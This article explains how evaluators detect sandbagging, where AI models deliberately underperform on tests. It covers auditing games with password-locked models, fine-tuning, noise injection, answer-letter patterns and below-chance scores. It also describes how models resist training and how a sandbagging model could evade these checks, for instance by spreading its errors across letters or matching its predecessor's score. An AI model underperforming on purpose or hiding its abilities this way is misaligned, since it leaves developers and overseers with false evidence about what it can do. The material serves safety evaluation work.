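Training on a different test was less reliable. Training Cedar on a transcript from GPQA Diamond raised its score by 17 points on the hacking test and 41 points in tic-tac-toe. But Oak, which held back only on hacking, did not improve on hacking when the blue team trained it on other subjects. Training the models to stop refusing did not raise either sandbagging model's scores.

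An evaluator who suspects a model is sandbagging on virology questions needs correct answers to those questions, and training the model to be helpful in general may not be enough.

Unlike many evaluators, the blue team was not allowed to compare the five models' results or work out which models the red team had started from. A developer comparing Cedar with the original 70-billion-parameter model would have seen large drops on many tests and had good reason to try fine-tuning. The game therefore shows how hard it is to judge a model in isolation, and comparing it with a predecessor can be a useful starting point.

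The game was also too small to give reliable error rates, with one blue team and two sandbagging models made from the same original. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons. On the other hand, unlike Cedar, a model that has to reason about when to hold back may leave signs of this in its transcripts.

A gain from fine-tuning still adds some evidence. In the example at the start, 6 sandbagging models and about 20 honest ones had unexplained drops. Suppose that training on one correct answer produces a large gain in 95% of the sandbagging models and 20% of the honest ones. The probability of sandbagging after such a gain is then 5.7 / (5.7 + 4.0), or 59%. This probability justifies a serious investigation but not a public accusation.

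### Whether a model can resist training

The blue team used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. This suits tasks where nobody can write a perfect answer but a grader can recognise a good one. It doesn't work if the model never makes a good attempt, because training then has no good behaviour to strengthen.

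In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to hold back on biosecurity and AI research tasks, then used reinforcement learning to try to restore the ability. Some of the models resisted this training but still performed normally on related tasks. A developer who saw only the failed training might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

Supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly restored the models' performance. The models were also fairly easy to detect, because another AI model could usually tell their work from that of models that were simply weaker. Jang and colleagues consider this encouraging but unsurprising, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned the habit from narrow training that further training could easily undo.

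The researchers also tested leading models that had not been trained to resist. When the prompt mentioned only that they were in training, these models rarely tried to influence the outcome by underperforming. They did so more often when the prompt gave them more information or a strategy, and rates were somewhat higher when they found the information in files. Many reasoned about the training without acting on it. Successful resistance has appeared only in models that researchers trained to resist.

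The evidence favours supervised fine-tuning for tests with clear answers. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), which studies models trained to sandbag, also notes that this method brings out hidden ability when a tester has the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But fine-tuning has the smallest advantage on long research tasks, for which nobody may be able to write an example answer. Training a reasoning model to imitate another model's work could also disrupt its reasoning and lower its score.

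The other obstacle is that outside testers can't always train the models they evaluate, as the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out. The testers then depend on the developer to do the training, which offers little protection if the developer wants a low score.

### Adding noise to the weights

Noise injection needs the weights too, but no correct demonstrations. Tice and colleagues proposed it in 2024. The tester first runs the test normally, then adds a small random number to each of the model's weights and runs it again. The tester repeats this with different random numbers, and then with larger ones, until the model stops working. The result is a ratio:

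improvement ratio = highest accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

Adding random noise to an honest model's weights usually makes it worse at the task, because its skills depend on the precise values set by training. A sandbagging model uses its weights both to do the task and to hold back. If a little noise disrupts the holding back without ruining the skill, the score rises.

In an invented example, an honest model scores 70% without noise and 69%, 66% and 31% as the noise increases. The ratio of its best score with noise to its score without noise is 0.99. A sandbagging model scores 40% without noise, then 43%, 54% and 22%, so its ratio is 1.35. The 54% is also a better estimate of its ability than the 40%.

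Tice and colleagues found that adding noise could raise the scores of models prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag, but tended to lower those of ordinary models. Jang and colleagues also saw a temporary rise in the scores of models they had trained to hold back. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) added noise to an ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy changed by less than a point and then suddenly collapsed.

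The method did much worse on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, using a variant that adds the noise through a small set of extra weights. Earlier, they had seen ratios of about 2 in models following an instruction to sandbag. For Cedar and Oak, the ratio averaged 1.09 on tests where they held back and 1.04 on tests where they did well. Cedar's score rose by up to a quarter on two tests, but it also rose, usually by less, when Cedar had its password and wasn't holding back.

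A gap of 0.05 between the two averages is too small to identify a sandbagging model from one test. The ratio is also biased upward because the evaluator picks the best of many noisy scores, so even an honest model can have a ratio slightly above 1. To judge whether a new model's ratio is unusual, the evaluator would have to run the same number of trials on its predecessor, which takes a lot of computing, especially on long tasks. Adding noise may also help a model that is doing badly for reasons other than sandbagging, such as an unsuitable prompt, so a higher score is better evidence of hidden ability than of sandbagging.

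### Patterns in the wrong answers

Some checks need only a model's answers. For example, a model that answers multiple-choice questions wrong on purpose may pick some letters more often than others.

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, told three small models to do badly on 2,000 questions with ten options each. Only Llama-3-8B clearly complied. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose option E 51.2% of the time. When Cacioli reordered the options so that each letter had different text, the model still chose E 49.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. The model seems to have chosen mostly by position, rather than working out the right answer and avoiding it.

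The main test that Cacioli specified in advance was inconclusive, despite the striking pattern in the totals. It required the model to keep the same letter on more than half of the questions after the options moved, but the model did so on 37.3%. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, since other unusual prompts might make an honest model favour one letter. A more capable model could also escape detection by spreading its wrong answers evenly across the letters.

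Gan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that had not been told to do badly. They trained the Qwen model to imitate a smaller one and varied how strongly the training took effect. When the two models scored about the same on reasoning questions, the trained model's most common letter made up 46% of its answers, compared with 27% for the smaller model. At the lowest scores, up to 97% of the trained model's new errors were the letter D. Two Llama models trained the same way favoured A.

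The difficulty of the missed questions gave another clue. A weak model normally does much worse on hard questions than on easy ones. The trained model had the same total score as the smaller one but solved 41% of the hardest third of the questions, compared with the smaller model's 15%, so it must have missed more of the easier ones. An evaluator can run this check on any test where other models' results show which questions are hard. But damage from post-training could also affect easy questions, so an unusual pattern of errors doesn't prove that a model is holding back.

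Other comparisons found no clear difference between the models. Two people sorted the models' reasoning errors into types without knowing which model had made them, and the proportions were the same for both models. On tasks that required calling a tool in a fixed format, the trained model's errors and difficulty profile closely matched the smaller model's. Anyone who knew about the check on letters could also remove much of that pattern.

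A score well below chance is a stronger sign. If a model's choices have nothing to do with the correct answers, its expected score can't be lower than the share of the rarest letter in the answer key, which is 25% when four letters are equally common. Forensic psychologists use the same idea to detect people who fake an impairment. When Gan and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to perform at 20% of its ability, it scored 1.2%, which it could hardly have done without recognising the correct answers.

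A score below chance does not prove intent, since misleading questions such as those in NeQA can also produce one. A normal score does not rule out intent either, because a model that holds back only a little will still score above chance. In Cacioli's earlier study of the same small models, none of the 12 combinations he tested scored significantly below chance, even though he had told the models to do badly.

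### A model that matches its predecessor

An evaluator who runs these checks only after a score drop will miss a model that aims for its predecessor's score. If the old model scored 70% and the new one could score 85% but deliberately scores 70%, the comparison shows no drop, so nobody reads the lost answers or tries fine-tuning. In the example at the start, 4 of the 10 sandbagging models had no drop. A model with no drop still has a 0.2% chance of sandbagging, down from 0.5% before the test, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

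Researchers have become better at training models to perform like weaker ones. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) reported "mediocre success" in training a model to give a weaker model's answers. Cedar later imitated a weaker model well enough to deceive the blue team. Gan and colleagues could set the Qwen model's score on reasoning questions to within 1.9 points of a target, on average.

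Models hit a target score much less accurately when they have only an instruction to follow. Claude Opus 5 normally scored 96.8% on the same questions. It scored 98.0% both when told to perform at 80% of its ability and when told to perform at 60%, but only 22.4% when told to aim for 40%. Even the trained Qwen model was accurate only on the kind of test its controls had been set for. With the same setting, it missed the target by 17 points on one public benchmark and 11 on another.

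An evaluator can compare the two models on new or private tests, where the new model has no information about its predecessor's score. A baseline estimated from other tests can also reveal the shortfall, unless the model holds back on those tests too.

When a test decides which safeguards a model needs, it is better to fine-tune the model on correct answers whether or not its score has dropped. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now because it can remove sandbagging without anyone having to prove it was there. The AI Security Institute still considers detection important, because a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in ways that the training would not fix.
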